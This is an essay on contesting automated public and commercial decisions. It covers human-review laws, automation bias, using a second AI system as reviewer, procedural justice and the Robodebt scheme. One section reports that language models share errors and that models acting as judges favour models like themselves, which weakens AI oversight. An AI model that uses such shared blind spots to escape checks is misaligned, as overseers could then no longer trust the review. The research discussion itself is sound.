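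The other reason applies in part. A model may combine hundreds of details in a way that no rule could describe, and a reviewer who tried to reweigh them all would probably do it badly. But Rosenberg also quotes Judge Henry Friendly, who saw little reason to defer on a question that has a yes-or-no answer for every case. One such question is whether the housing office may treat a high electricity bill as evidence of a partner. A tribunal can answer it afresh without claiming to weigh details better than the model.

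Even a deferential reviewer would reverse some of a model's decisions. According to Martha Davis, a decider abuses guided discretion if he considers the wrong factors or leaves out a necessary one. If the man at the address is the claimant's brother, and the model has no input for family relationships, its decision leaves out a necessary factor and the claimant should win under either standard.

### When the model is more accurate than the reviewer

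The best argument for deferring to a model, which Rosenberg's list omits, is that the model may be right more often than the person reviewing it. Suppose the housing office's model refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and a reviewer who reads the same files judges 80% of the claims correctly. If she decides all 1,000 afresh, she corrects 80 of the wrong refusals but overturns 180 of the 900 right ones, which raises the total number of mistakes from 100 to 200.

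The result changes if she reviews only the cases that people appeal. Let W be the number of wrong refusals she reviews, R the number of right ones, and a the share of each that she judges correctly. Fresh review reduces the number of mistakes if aW > (1 − a)R, which is the same as

a > R/(R + W).

She must be right more often than the model was in the cases she reviews. If she reviews all 1,000, she must be right more than 90% of the time. Suppose instead only 200 people appeal, and 80 of them were wrongly refused. Then she only needs to be right more than 60% of the time.

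| Cases reviewed | Reviewer's accuracy | Wrong refusals corrected | Right refusals overturned | Mistakes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| All 1,000, same files | 80% | 80 | 180 | 200 |
| 200 appeals, same files | 80% | 64 | 24 | 60 |
| 200 appeals, new evidence | 90% | 72 | 12 | 40 |

A model's average accuracy is therefore a weak reason to defer to it on appeal, because appealed cases are not typical. The third row is probably too optimistic, though, because a file that misled the model may also mislead the reviewer. She could then be right less than 80% of the time on the cases she is supposed to correct.

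New evidence is the better answer to that problem. The model's record of accuracy covers only the information it uses, and nobody has measured how accurate it is when there is also a signed job contract or a tenancy agreement that it never considered. The reviewer of Ruth's loan application could still start from the model's score of 0.78 and ask how far the new job should move it. The reviewer would then defer to the model on the information it used and judge everything else afresh, which seems right for a decision based on a probability. When documents settle the question, as they often can for a lodger, the reviewer can ignore the score.

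### What the law asks of a human reviewer

Someone who reviews a model's decisions needs the competence to understand the case, the information to judge it and the authority to change the result. Colorado's 2026 Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers all three in its definition of "meaningful human review". According to a summary by the law firm Duane Morris (2026), the reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must consider the relevant primary evidence available and may not simply default to the system's output. She must also know enough to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it, although the company need not disclose source code or model weights.

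The state has proposed more detailed rules. Under the Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Senior managers may not steer her decision, and the company must protect her from retaliation. The department's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) sets a public hearing for 26 October 2026.

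The draft also lets the reviewer choose between kinds of review, and its examples show why the choice matters. A property company's software predicts that a tenant won't pay her rent, so the company declines to renew her lease. She discovers that the software counted rental violations that an investigation had cleared her of. Rerunning the software wouldn't help because it can't take the investigation into account, so the reviewer must look at the tenant's evidence. In a variation, the data are correct, but the tenant has no violations and has always paid on time. The reviewer suspects a malfunction and has the software audited. If the audit finds a fault that the company can't fix, the reviewer must decide the case de novo.

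The review in the last example is much more limited. A shopper applies for a store's credit card at the till, and software turns him down. The reviewer checks that the software worked as intended and finds that his credit score was below the cut-off. She confirms the refusal without looking at any other evidence.

The shopper's review covered the software, not his application. That may be enough for a store card, but under the same approach Ruth would lose if she didn't mention her new job when asking for a review. The standard of review can therefore depend on what a person writes in her request, and few applicants will know that. A company could ask on the form whether the applicant has relevant facts that the system did not consider.

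The right to review also applies only where review is "commercially reasonable". The company has to prove that review isn't commercially reasonable, and the draft presumes that it is when someone faces a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing.

The draft is wrong to treat a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful, because a reviewer who tossed a coin would reverse half the decisions she saw. The records that the draft requires are a better guide. They include the times at which the reviewer worked, the evidence she had and her written justification. A regulator could use them to identify a reviewer who confirms a refusal every two minutes.

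California's test of human involvement, as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, also covers the reviewer's competence, information and authority. If a business offers a human appeal instead of an opt-out, the reviewer must also consider the information the consumer submits, according to the National Law Review. These requirements do not include independence from whoever made the first decision. According to another National Law Review article, fairly senior staff will probably do the reviews, since junior employees rarely have the authority to change decisions. Senior staff may also be the people who bought the software.

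### Whether people correct a model or follow it

A reviewer can pass all these tests and still agree with the software too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

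Training does not reliably prevent automation bias. Qazi, Ali, Khawaja and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six pieces of advice. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. A housing office that sends its reviewers on a course about automation bias shouldn't assume that they will catch the model's mistakes.

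People can also err by overruling a model that is right. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% outperformed it. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking events.

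The child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool that estimates the risk to a child. For a time, a software fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs and display wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that call workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even if departing from it required a supervisor's approval. The workers did not know about the fault, but they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records.

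The radiologists had only the image and the suggestion, whereas the hotline workers and the successful judges had information that the software did not, which helps reconcile these findings. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where they were worse. A reviewer with a claimant's tenancy agreement in front of her is more likely to be better than the AI. But none of these studies tested decisions that the affected person had objected to, so the idea that a specific complaint makes reviewers more alert is still a guess.

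When a reviewer sees an AI system's findings also matters. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi, Lungren and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine X-rays with help from an AI system. Some saw the system's findings straight away, while others had to record a provisional answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the system less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first did not make them take longer.

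So hiding the score makes a reviewer more independent but not necessarily more accurate. Independence is probably worth more on an appeal than in that experiment, because the score has already influenced the first decision and the claimant is asking for a second opinion. The reviewer could read the claimant's evidence, write down a provisional view, and only then look at the score and the factors behind it. If the score changes her mind, she should have to say which fact it brought to her attention. When the decision depends on a probability, as Ruth's does, the reviewer will need the score before she finishes, since she has no better way to estimate how often people with similar details repay.

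### Huq's case for a better machine decision

Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Someone finally looked into the result and found the mistake. The law professor Huq retells this story, which comes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Huq uses it to argue against a right to have a human decide, although it seems to show why people need one.

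Huq points out that people have already made many choices in building any model, so a right to a human decision must mean a right to human review after the model has classified someone. He thinks such review would often make decisions worse. He cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that machine forecasts could cut repeat offending among released defendants from 20% to 10%, and research in which probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions less accurate. His largest example is federal sentencing, where the differences between judges grew, and in some places almost doubled, after the US Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. That example is weaker than the others, because growing disagreement between judges doesn't show that the guidelines had been right.

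Huq then considers a narrower right, under which only people with bad results could appeal, perhaps only those with scores near the threshold. He has three objections. The first is that people whom the model classified correctly will appeal too. He calls them the Elizabeth Taylors, and he expects money and education to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. If the rightly refused appeal as often as the wrongly refused, then by the earlier formula the reviewer must again be right more than 90% of the time. The objection is serious, but how serious depends on the scheme. For example, the high success rate of British disability benefit appeals is hard to explain if appellants were no more likely than anyone else to have been wronged.

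His next objection is that many laws list the facts that count, so anything else the person wants to say is irrelevant. An empty road, for example, doesn't exempt a driver from a speed limit. But people often appeal because the authority has one of the listed facts wrong. Taylor disputed the flag rather than asking for an exception to the rules on housing assistance.

Finally, Huq argues that if a model lacks some relevant information, its operator should improve the model instead of correcting one person's result at a time. That might help the next applicant, but it would not have given Taylor somewhere to live. Huq also argues that an error alone doesn't establish that anyone wronged Taylor, and he draws a comparison with the standard of proof in criminal trials, which accepts that juries will convict some innocent people. But this comparison works against him, because a legal system that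 accepts some wrongful convictions still lets convicted people appeal.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. In statistics, a model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that 83% of the claimants it scores at 0.83 have undeclared partners. Huq uses the term more broadly, to mean that the system should not rely on flawed training data and should meet the usual standards of its industry. He leaves the requirements of due process, privacy and equality for later work.

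It isn't clear how someone like Taylor would use this right. She would have to show that the system as a whole was defective, which takes data about thousands of other people. The Houston teachers lost on that kind of argument, and only their narrower claim about checking their own scores survived. Even a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong about 17 of every 100 claimants with a score of 0.83, and Huq's right would give those 17 no grounds for complaint.

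Other writers share his doubts about human reviewers but not his conclusion. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, so the policies make flawed software look safe. He would require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that it should use one at all and that its form of oversight works. John Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, objects to judging legal decisions by their outputs alone. He thinks it also matters whether whoever decides can explain the decision and answer for it, though he does not conclude that software could never properly replace a judge.

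Huq is most persuasive against a right to have a person redo the model's work from the same data. An appeal with new evidence is a different procedure, and his sentencing and probation examples provide little evidence about it. He accepts audits of the whole system, and excludes from his argument decisions that require ethical judgment or for which there is too little data. The remaining practical disagreement is largely about money, since an office can't spend the same 10,000 on both reviewers and testing its model.

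### A second system as the reviewer

An office could avoid some of that expense by having another AI system decide the appeals. Software already helps human reviewers. *Government by Algorithm* (2020), a report by Engstrom, Ho, Sharkey and colleagues, describes Insight, a program the US Social Security Administration uses to check draft decisions on disability claims for possible errors. The agency's Appeals Council also uses Insight, which flags problems for staff to examine but does not decide appeals.

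Letting an automated system decide appeals would be unlawful in some places. The French Constitutional Council's conditions and the EU's Digital Services Act both rule out a purely automated second decision. The draft from the Colorado Department of Law would also bar automated decision-making technology from assisting in a meaningful human review. That would stop a company from having one model approve another's work while a clerk signs the result. Depending on how broadly the state reads the ban, it might also stop a reviewer from using software to find the relevant page in a long medical file.

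In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the language model GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and how consistent the decision under appeal was with precedent. The judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent, while GPT-4o did the opposite. Changing its instructions did not make it behave like the judges. Some claimants might prefer a reviewer who follows precedent, but the experiment did not measure how often the decisions were right. It also used a single case and a model that newer ones have since replaced.

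A second system can be very accurate and still miss many of the first one's mistakes. Suppose the housing office's model wrongly refuses 100 people, and the reviewing system is right 90% of the time. If its errors are unrelated to the first model's, it corrects 90 of the refusals. But if 50 of the refusals came from a faulty database that both systems use, it repeats those 50 errors and corrects 45 of the others. The office might then take the two systems' agreement on the remaining 55 people as confirmation that those refusals were right.

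Buying the systems from different companies may not help much. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when different companies built them. Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that language models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them.

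The hotline workers were useful because they had different information, and a reviewing system would be more useful if it did too. It could compare the claimant's tenancy agreement with the facts in the office's file and pass any conflict to a person. Before relying on it even for that, the office should run it on refusals that a tribunal has already overturned and count how many it would have upheld. A high overall accuracy figure would not show this, because most refusals are right and a system that upheld every refusal would score 90%.

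## Making the appeal fair in the eyes of the person affected

Claimants who lose an appeal might still feel that nobody listened to them, even if the housing office's review system catches most wrong refusals. People judge a decision by how it was made as well as by what they got, and psychologists call the fairness of that process procedural justice. Claimants are more likely to accept a refusal after an appeal they thought was fair. That helps everyone if the refusal was right, but if it was wrong, a claimant may give up money she is owed.

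### Having a say

In *Procedural Justice* (1975), the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker distinguished two kinds of control in a dispute. A party has process control if she can influence the evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears, and decision control if she can influence the result directly. A housing claimant who explains her living arrangements to the official has process control. She would have decision control if the office needed her agreement to refuse her claim.

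In one of Thibaut and Walker's experiments, students played rival companies in a business game, and a trial followed when one company accused the other of spying. In some trials a lawyer argued for each side, while in others a single investigator gathered the evidence for the judge. The students were more satisfied when each side had its own lawyer, whether they won or lost. Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted process control mainly because they expected it to produce a fairer result.

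Influence over the outcome only partly explains why people find a process fairer when they can speak. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) gave 179 students a task with a target that the experimenter set. Some students gave their opinion before the target was set, some gave it only afterwards, when it could no longer change anything, and some never gave it. Those who spoke beforehand thought the process was fairest, but even those who spoke too late thought it was fairer than those who never spoke did. Allan Lind and the psychologist Tom Tyler argued that this happens because people treat the chance to speak as a sign that the authority respects them.

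Tyler also studied people with something at stake. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents, many of whom had recently dealt with the police or courts. They judged the authorities more by whether the procedure seemed fair than by whether they got what they wanted. In an earlier article, he found that having a say made little difference unless people believed the authority had considered what they said. These were interviews rather than experiments, so some people may have called a procedure unfair because they lost.

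Gerald Leventhal (1980) proposed six criteria that people use to judge a procedure. Applied to the housing office, they are:

- consistency, which means treating similar claimants alike;
- suppression of bias, so that nobody with a stake in the result decides the claim;
- accuracy of the information about the claimant;
- correctability, which means that someone can change a wrong decision;
- representativeness, or taking account of the concerns of the people affected;
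- ethicality, which would rule out spying on the claimant's bedroom.

An appeal makes a decision correctable. It can also improve accuracy if the claimant is allowed to add evidence, but it may not make decisions more consistent if only some people appeal.

### Experiments on appeals against software

In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) had people choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) report that the type and speed of the review mattered more than who carried it out.

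People may want a human reviewer because they think a human is easier to persuade. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) found that the preference was stronger among people who wanted more control over their lives. If people prefer human reviewers because they expect to persuade them, the preference isn't evidence that humans make better decisions, or even that people believe they do.

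Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested whether offering an appeal makes a decision seem fairer. They showed 267 people recruited online a story about Kim, who applies to a bank for a loan and is refused. The loan was for a house in some versions and a holiday in others. The researchers also varied whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee checked cases in which the software had low confidence, and the options for appeal. Depending on the version, the bank offered no appeal, let Kim object and add information, or let Kim ask a different person to make a new decision using the original information.

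Both kinds of appeal made the process seem fairer. The effect size was 0.14, meaning the appeal options accounted for about 14% of the variation in fairness ratings that the other factors in the experiment did not explain. But the rating was an average of seven questions, one of which asked whether the decision could be corrected. The effect on that question alone was 0.46, compared with 0.10 on the question about having a voice. Part of the overall improvement may therefore reflect only participants noticing that Kim could appeal.

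Participants disagreed on average both that Kim had a voice and that Kim could influence the outcome, even when the bank offered an appeal.

| What Kim could do | Had a voice | Could influence the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and add information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Ask a different person to decide afresh | −0.65 | −1.30 |

The participants never learned what happened when Kim appealed, so the experiment measured their reaction to the offer of an appeal, not to the experience of one. They also had nothing at stake.

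Explanations strongly improved ratings of the information Kim received, with an effect size of 0.22, but they did not make an appeal seem fairer. This is somewhat surprising because, as *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) argues, people need explanations to make solid arguments. Participants who only read about Kim didn't have to write an appeal, so they may not have noticed how hard it would be without an explanation.

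In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios ran an experiment comparing several designs for appealing against automated content moderation on social media with having no appeal. None of the designs measurably improved how fair, accountable or trustworthy the decisions seemed, or how much control users felt they had. Many of the appeals people wrote went beyond the decision and objected to automation, inconsistent enforcement or moderation in general. A better appeal form can't resolve those objections, which may help to explain why appeals worked less well here than in the loan story.

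In the largest and most recent of these experiments, Wang and colleagues showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which one in each pair they would rather have judge them. The researchers varied each feature of the systems independently, so they could estimate how much it changed the chance that someone would choose a system.

| Change to the hiring system | Change in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
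|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | +28.5 |
| A human re-reviews rejections on request | +15.6 |
| Applicants can choose a human from the start | +12.9 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
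| An independent auditor checks for bias | +6.8 |

For applicants, an audit therefore does not make up for a missing appeal, although it might prevent more mistakes. Applicants also cared a lot about who made the first decision, whereas human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair Kim's refusal seemed. These results need not conflict, because the employee in Kim's story checked only uncertain cases, while a human in the hiring experiment made the final decision. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up to the loan study, supports this interpretation. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025), a dissertation that includes both studies, reports that human intervention made decisions seem fairer in the follow-up. The effect depended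 on the decision-maker's profile, the type of model and the source of the data.

### When a fair appeal corrects nothing

If job seekers valued an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, they should value it more when there are more mistakes to correct. If appeals reverse half of all wrongful rejections, they rescue 5 of every 100 qualified applicants when the system wrongly rejects 10% of them, and 15 when it wrongly rejects 30%. On the simplest version of this view, an appeal worth 15.6 points on average would be worth about 8 points at the lower error rate and 23 at the higher one. Wang and colleagues found that an appeal's value was almost the same at both rates, and their estimates were consistent only with a difference of less than 3 points in either direction.

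One explanation is that people value being able to object for its own sake, like the students who spoke too late to change their target. But the job seekers learned only that a human re-review was available, not how often it succeeded, so some may have assumed that an employer with a bad system would also have bad appeals. That would offset the greater need for an appeal. Either way, the result suggests that an operator could make its system more attractive by offering an appeal, without showing that the appeal works.

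Evidence from real disputes makes this more worrying. *Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution* (Lind, Kulik, Ambrose and de Vera Park, 1993) studied lawsuits that American federal courts had sent to arbitration. Either side could reject the arbitrator's award and go to trial, and people who thought the hearing was fair were more likely to accept the award. An operator whose own staff hear the first appeal could benefit in the same way, because people who think that hearing was fair may not go on to an independent tribunal.

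Suppose 100 wrongly refused housing claimants go through an office's internal review, which corrects only 10 of the refusals. Half of the other 90 appeal to a tribunal, which corrects 75% of the refusals it hears, so about 34 more people get the money they are owed. The office then trains its reviewers to be warmer on the telephone, but they still correct only 10 refusals in 100. If claimants are now more willing to accept the answer and only a third of the 90 appeal, the tribunal corrects 22 or 23. About 11 more people go without their money, and the office's satisfaction scores probably rise.

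In *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005), Robert MacCoun discusses the risk that authorities will use fair-seeming procedures to make people accept bad results. Reassuringly, such procedures do not always satisfy people. Kim's appeal left the ratings for voice below zero, and the appeals against content moderation changed nothing. In *Effects of "Voice" and Peer Opinions on Responses to Inequity*, Folger and colleagues (1979) also found that having a voice could backfire when people learned that a peer thought the result was unfair. Claimants who discuss their cases with each other may therefore become angrier about a sham appeal than about having no appeal, but someone who deals with the office alone will not hear a peer's opinion.

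The legal scholar Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that a system can perform well without people accepting its authority. He calls an authority legitimate when the people under it widely believe that it uses its power rightfully. His main example is social media, where platforms gave far more people an audience but faced growing anger about who made the rules. Meta's responses included the Oversight Board, a court-like body that publishes reasoned decisions on moderation disputes. Abiri thinks such bodies can make moderation less arbitrary but cannot justify the company having so much power over public speech.

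Abiri is right that accuracy alone won't make people accept a system. But an appeal that most people believe is fair can still be inaccurate. Britain's benefits department, for example, could have made its compulsory reviews much more courteous while keeping its target for upholding decisions. Abiri's proposal allows for this by requiring an impartial reviewer and effective redress as well as an accessible way to object.

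### Letting the claimant speak and answering her

The best-supported design choice is to let people state their case, preferably before the decision. Lind and his colleagues found that speaking beforehand seemed fairer than speaking afterwards, and it also gives the official a chance to avoid the mistake. The housing office in the earlier example could telephone the claimant and ask about the lodger before stopping the benefit. A claimant who doesn't answer would still need an appeal.

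Asking for more information can also reduce reviewers' workload. *AppealMod* (Atreja, 2023) describes a system that asked people banned from a Reddit community for further details before a volunteer moderator looked at their appeal. In a four-month randomised experiment in a community of more than 29 million users, moderators had to review only about 30% of the initial appeals but granted roughly as many as before. Unlike Kim's readers, these users had real bans to overturn, but the results measure the moderators' work, not how fair the users thought the process was. An extra form may also discourage people more when they are appealing about rent and have trouble reading or writing.

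The reviewer should also answer the points the claimant raised. Tyler's finding that people need to believe the authority considered their views supports this well, although it comes from dealings with police and courts. If the claimant says the shared account was only for electricity, the reviewer should say whether the bank statements confirm it and why that does or doesn't change the result. The reviewer should record these answers before any software drafts the letter, because a language model can write a polite reply to points nobody has considered. A tribunal should be able to see that record.

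There is less evidence for giving the reviewer's name. People in these experiments often preferred a human, but none of the experiments compared a named reviewer with an anonymous one. A name would give the claimant someone to ask for if she has a question, and would make it harder for the office to pretend that a person was involved. A direct telephone number might work as well.

A fast answer would probably help too. In free comments on the loan story, 47 of the 267 participants named speed as an advantage of a process without human involvement, while 75 wanted more human involvement. The office can't fully satisfy both groups, but it could correct simple errors in the file within a day and reserve longer conversations for disputes about whether someone is a lodger or a partner.

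People affected by these systems have also helped to design appeals. For *Contestability For Content Moderation*, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) held workshops with people from communities that had experienced problems with moderation. The participants' proposals included better communication, more compassion, and representation of affected communities in the process. For her dissertation, Yurrita Semperena interviewed people about software that looks for illegal holiday rentals, and found that they relied on officials and third parties to help them understand a decision and needed social support to challenge it. A housing appeal that requires the claimant to deal with the office alone, through a web form, would make such help harder to get. Interviews and workshops can reveal needs that a survey would miss, but they can't show how much each proposal would improve perceived fairness.

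### Designing the whole system for contestation

Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, reviewed research published between 2016 and 2021 and combined its recommendations into a framework. They argue that people should be able to influence an AI system while its designers are building it as well as after it has made a decision. Their framework has five features of the system itself, which could look like this in the housing office:

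| Feature | In the housing office |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | A second system checks each refusal, and a person examines any disagreement |
| Interactive control | The claimant or caseworker can correct a decision or add missing facts |
| Explanations | The letter describes how the system reached the result and justifies it |
| Requests for human review | The claimant can ask someone to step in |
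| Tools for scrutiny | Claimants and outside groups can examine how the system works |

The other half of the framework is six practices for the people who develop and run the system. They include safeguards before launch, quality checks during development and after deployment, measures to reduce risks, and oversight by third parties. The least familiar is an "agonistic" approach to development, in which developers invite people to argue about choices of data and model instead of assuming that everyone agrees. For example, a tenants' group could object to the housing system's use of electricity bills before anyone is refused because of them.

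The framework is useful as a checklist, but Alfrink and colleagues present it as preliminary and leave testing it to others. A second system, for instance, is a weak safeguard if it shares the first one's faulty data. The framework also draws on the legal scholar Claudia Sarra's argument that contesting a decision requires the affected person and whoever controls the system to exchange arguments, so human involvement alone is not enough. This requirement fits Tyler's finding about being heard. It is also a harder test than a satisfaction survey, because someone in the housing office must be able to change the decision when the claimant has the better argument.

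## From one reversal to a correction of the system

Suppose a tribunal awards a claimant her housing benefit because the man at her address turns out to be her brother. If an official refused the claim, he may have misread a document, and there is little reason to suspect his other decisions. If a model refused it because it has no input for family relationships, it has probably made the same mistake about other claimants who let a room to a brother, and it will keep making it.

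How many other people the same error affects depends on why the appeal succeeded. A typing error in the claimant's file may affect nobody else, while a fault in the database behind the file could affect thousands. Some reversals don't reveal a fault in the model, because even a well-calibrated model is wrong about some claimants, who may win their appeals with new evidence. The office therefore needs to record the reason for each reversal as well as the result.

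### One file or every later case

A court's ruling can set a precedent that later decision-makers must follow in similar cases. When an internal reviewer reverses a refusal, the reversal usually changes only that case and leaves the model as it was. Even a binding precedent doesn't affect a model's decisions until someone changes the software to apply it.

Authorities don't always apply a ruling to everyone it logically covers. In the early 1980s the US Social Security Administration followed some appeals court rulings on disability benefits only for the person who had won, and applied its own policy to everyone else. *Nonacquiescence by Federal Administrative Agencies* (Estreicher and Revesz, 1989) argues that an agency can justify this only temporarily, while it makes reasonable attempts to persuade the courts that its policy is lawful. This is a sensible compromise, since the first ruling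 on a question may be wrong, but it requires the agency to keep defending its policy in court.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover welfare overpayments by comparing the income people had declared with their employers' reports to the tax office. It began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated the scheme, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the commission's overview.

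The law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight, but employers often reported only a total for the year. If someone did not explain a discrepancy, the system divided the employer's figure evenly across the period the employer had given.

Suppose a student earns 1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her employer reports 13,000 for the year, which the system averages to 500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100, she appears to have been overpaid by 200 a fortnight, or 2,600 in total. The scheme added a 10% penalty, so she would get a bill for 2,860 when she owed nothing.

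Officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious discrepancies a year by hand, and asked employers for details when they needed them. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Officials deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters. Some recipients logged on and confirmed that the annual total was right, but were not warned that the system would then average it.

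The department had reason to expect mistakes. In its own 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the manual calculation, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That year, government lawyers also warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

### Why hundreds of rulings did not stop it

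People could appeal to the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard cases in private and did not publish its decisions. In March 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, held that averaged income was not enough evidence to prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, says that Carney had invited the department to the hearing and asked it to address questions of law. The department did not attend, and the written submission it sent did not address two of the questions.

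The department did what the tribunal ordered in each case, for example by obtaining other evidence of a person's income, but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, which usually published its decisions, but it never did. Its lawyers had found no error of law to appeal against. In May 2018 a recommendation against appealing included the warning that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, later admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the scheme (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)).

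Between 2016 and 2022, the first tier questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in about 114. Under Estreicher and Revesz's standard, this disagreement was a reason to ask a higher tribunal or court to settle the question, but the department treated it as permission to continue. The department also failed to tell tribunal members in later cases about the rulings against it, so each appellant had to argue the point from the beginning.

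Losing individual appeals was cheap for the government. It eventually refunded an average of about A$1,960 per person. At that rate, cancelling the debts in all 431 cases would have cost less than A$1 million, while the debts it later refunded or wrote off came to about A$2.5 billion. An operator in this position has good reason to accept each defeat quietly and avoid a ruling that applies to everyone.

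Other checks did not correct the system either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government agencies, reported in April 2017 that the system calculated accurate debts from the information available to it. Ministers and officials then cited his report against their critics. In August 2018 an outside law firm gave draft advice that averaging was unlawful, but officials neither had the advice finalised nor acted on it.

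### What did stop it

In February 2019 a recipient, Madeleine Masterton, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Government lawyers advised that averaging could not prove the debt. The department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before the court ruled on averaging. In June another recipient, Deanna Amato, brought a similar challenge.

In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government then settled Amato's case and accepted a court declaration to that effect. On 19 November 2019 it announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone. The same day, recipients started a class action on behalf of everyone affected. In May 2020, after the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the main claim, it promised to cancel every debt based even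 partly on averaging. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion.

By late January 2017, weeks before Carney's March ruling, the department had already raised averaged debts against 99,404 people. Carney was therefore too optimistic when he told ABC News (2023) that only a few hundred people might have suffered if the department had acted on his rulings. But acting on the March ruling could have spared most of the people who received debts later, and people who already had debts could have got their money back sooner.

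The commission recommended publishing important first-tier decisions and bringing them to senior officials' attention. Australia replaced the tribunal in 2024. The law that made this change requires the new tribunal to publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications and to report systemic problems to ministers. The new tribunal can also compel an agency to attend a hearing. Its president can refer an important case to a senior panel, and other members must then take the panel's decision into account in similar cases.

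Kyrou, who was president of the old tribunal, thought these powers would have led it to confront Robodebt by March 2017. This is plausible, but the powers depend on someone noticing the pattern and choosing to use them. Kyrou acknowledged that an agency could still avoid a ruling from the senior panel by settling the case. Telling ministers about a problem also does little if they are already defending the scheme in public, as they were in 2017.

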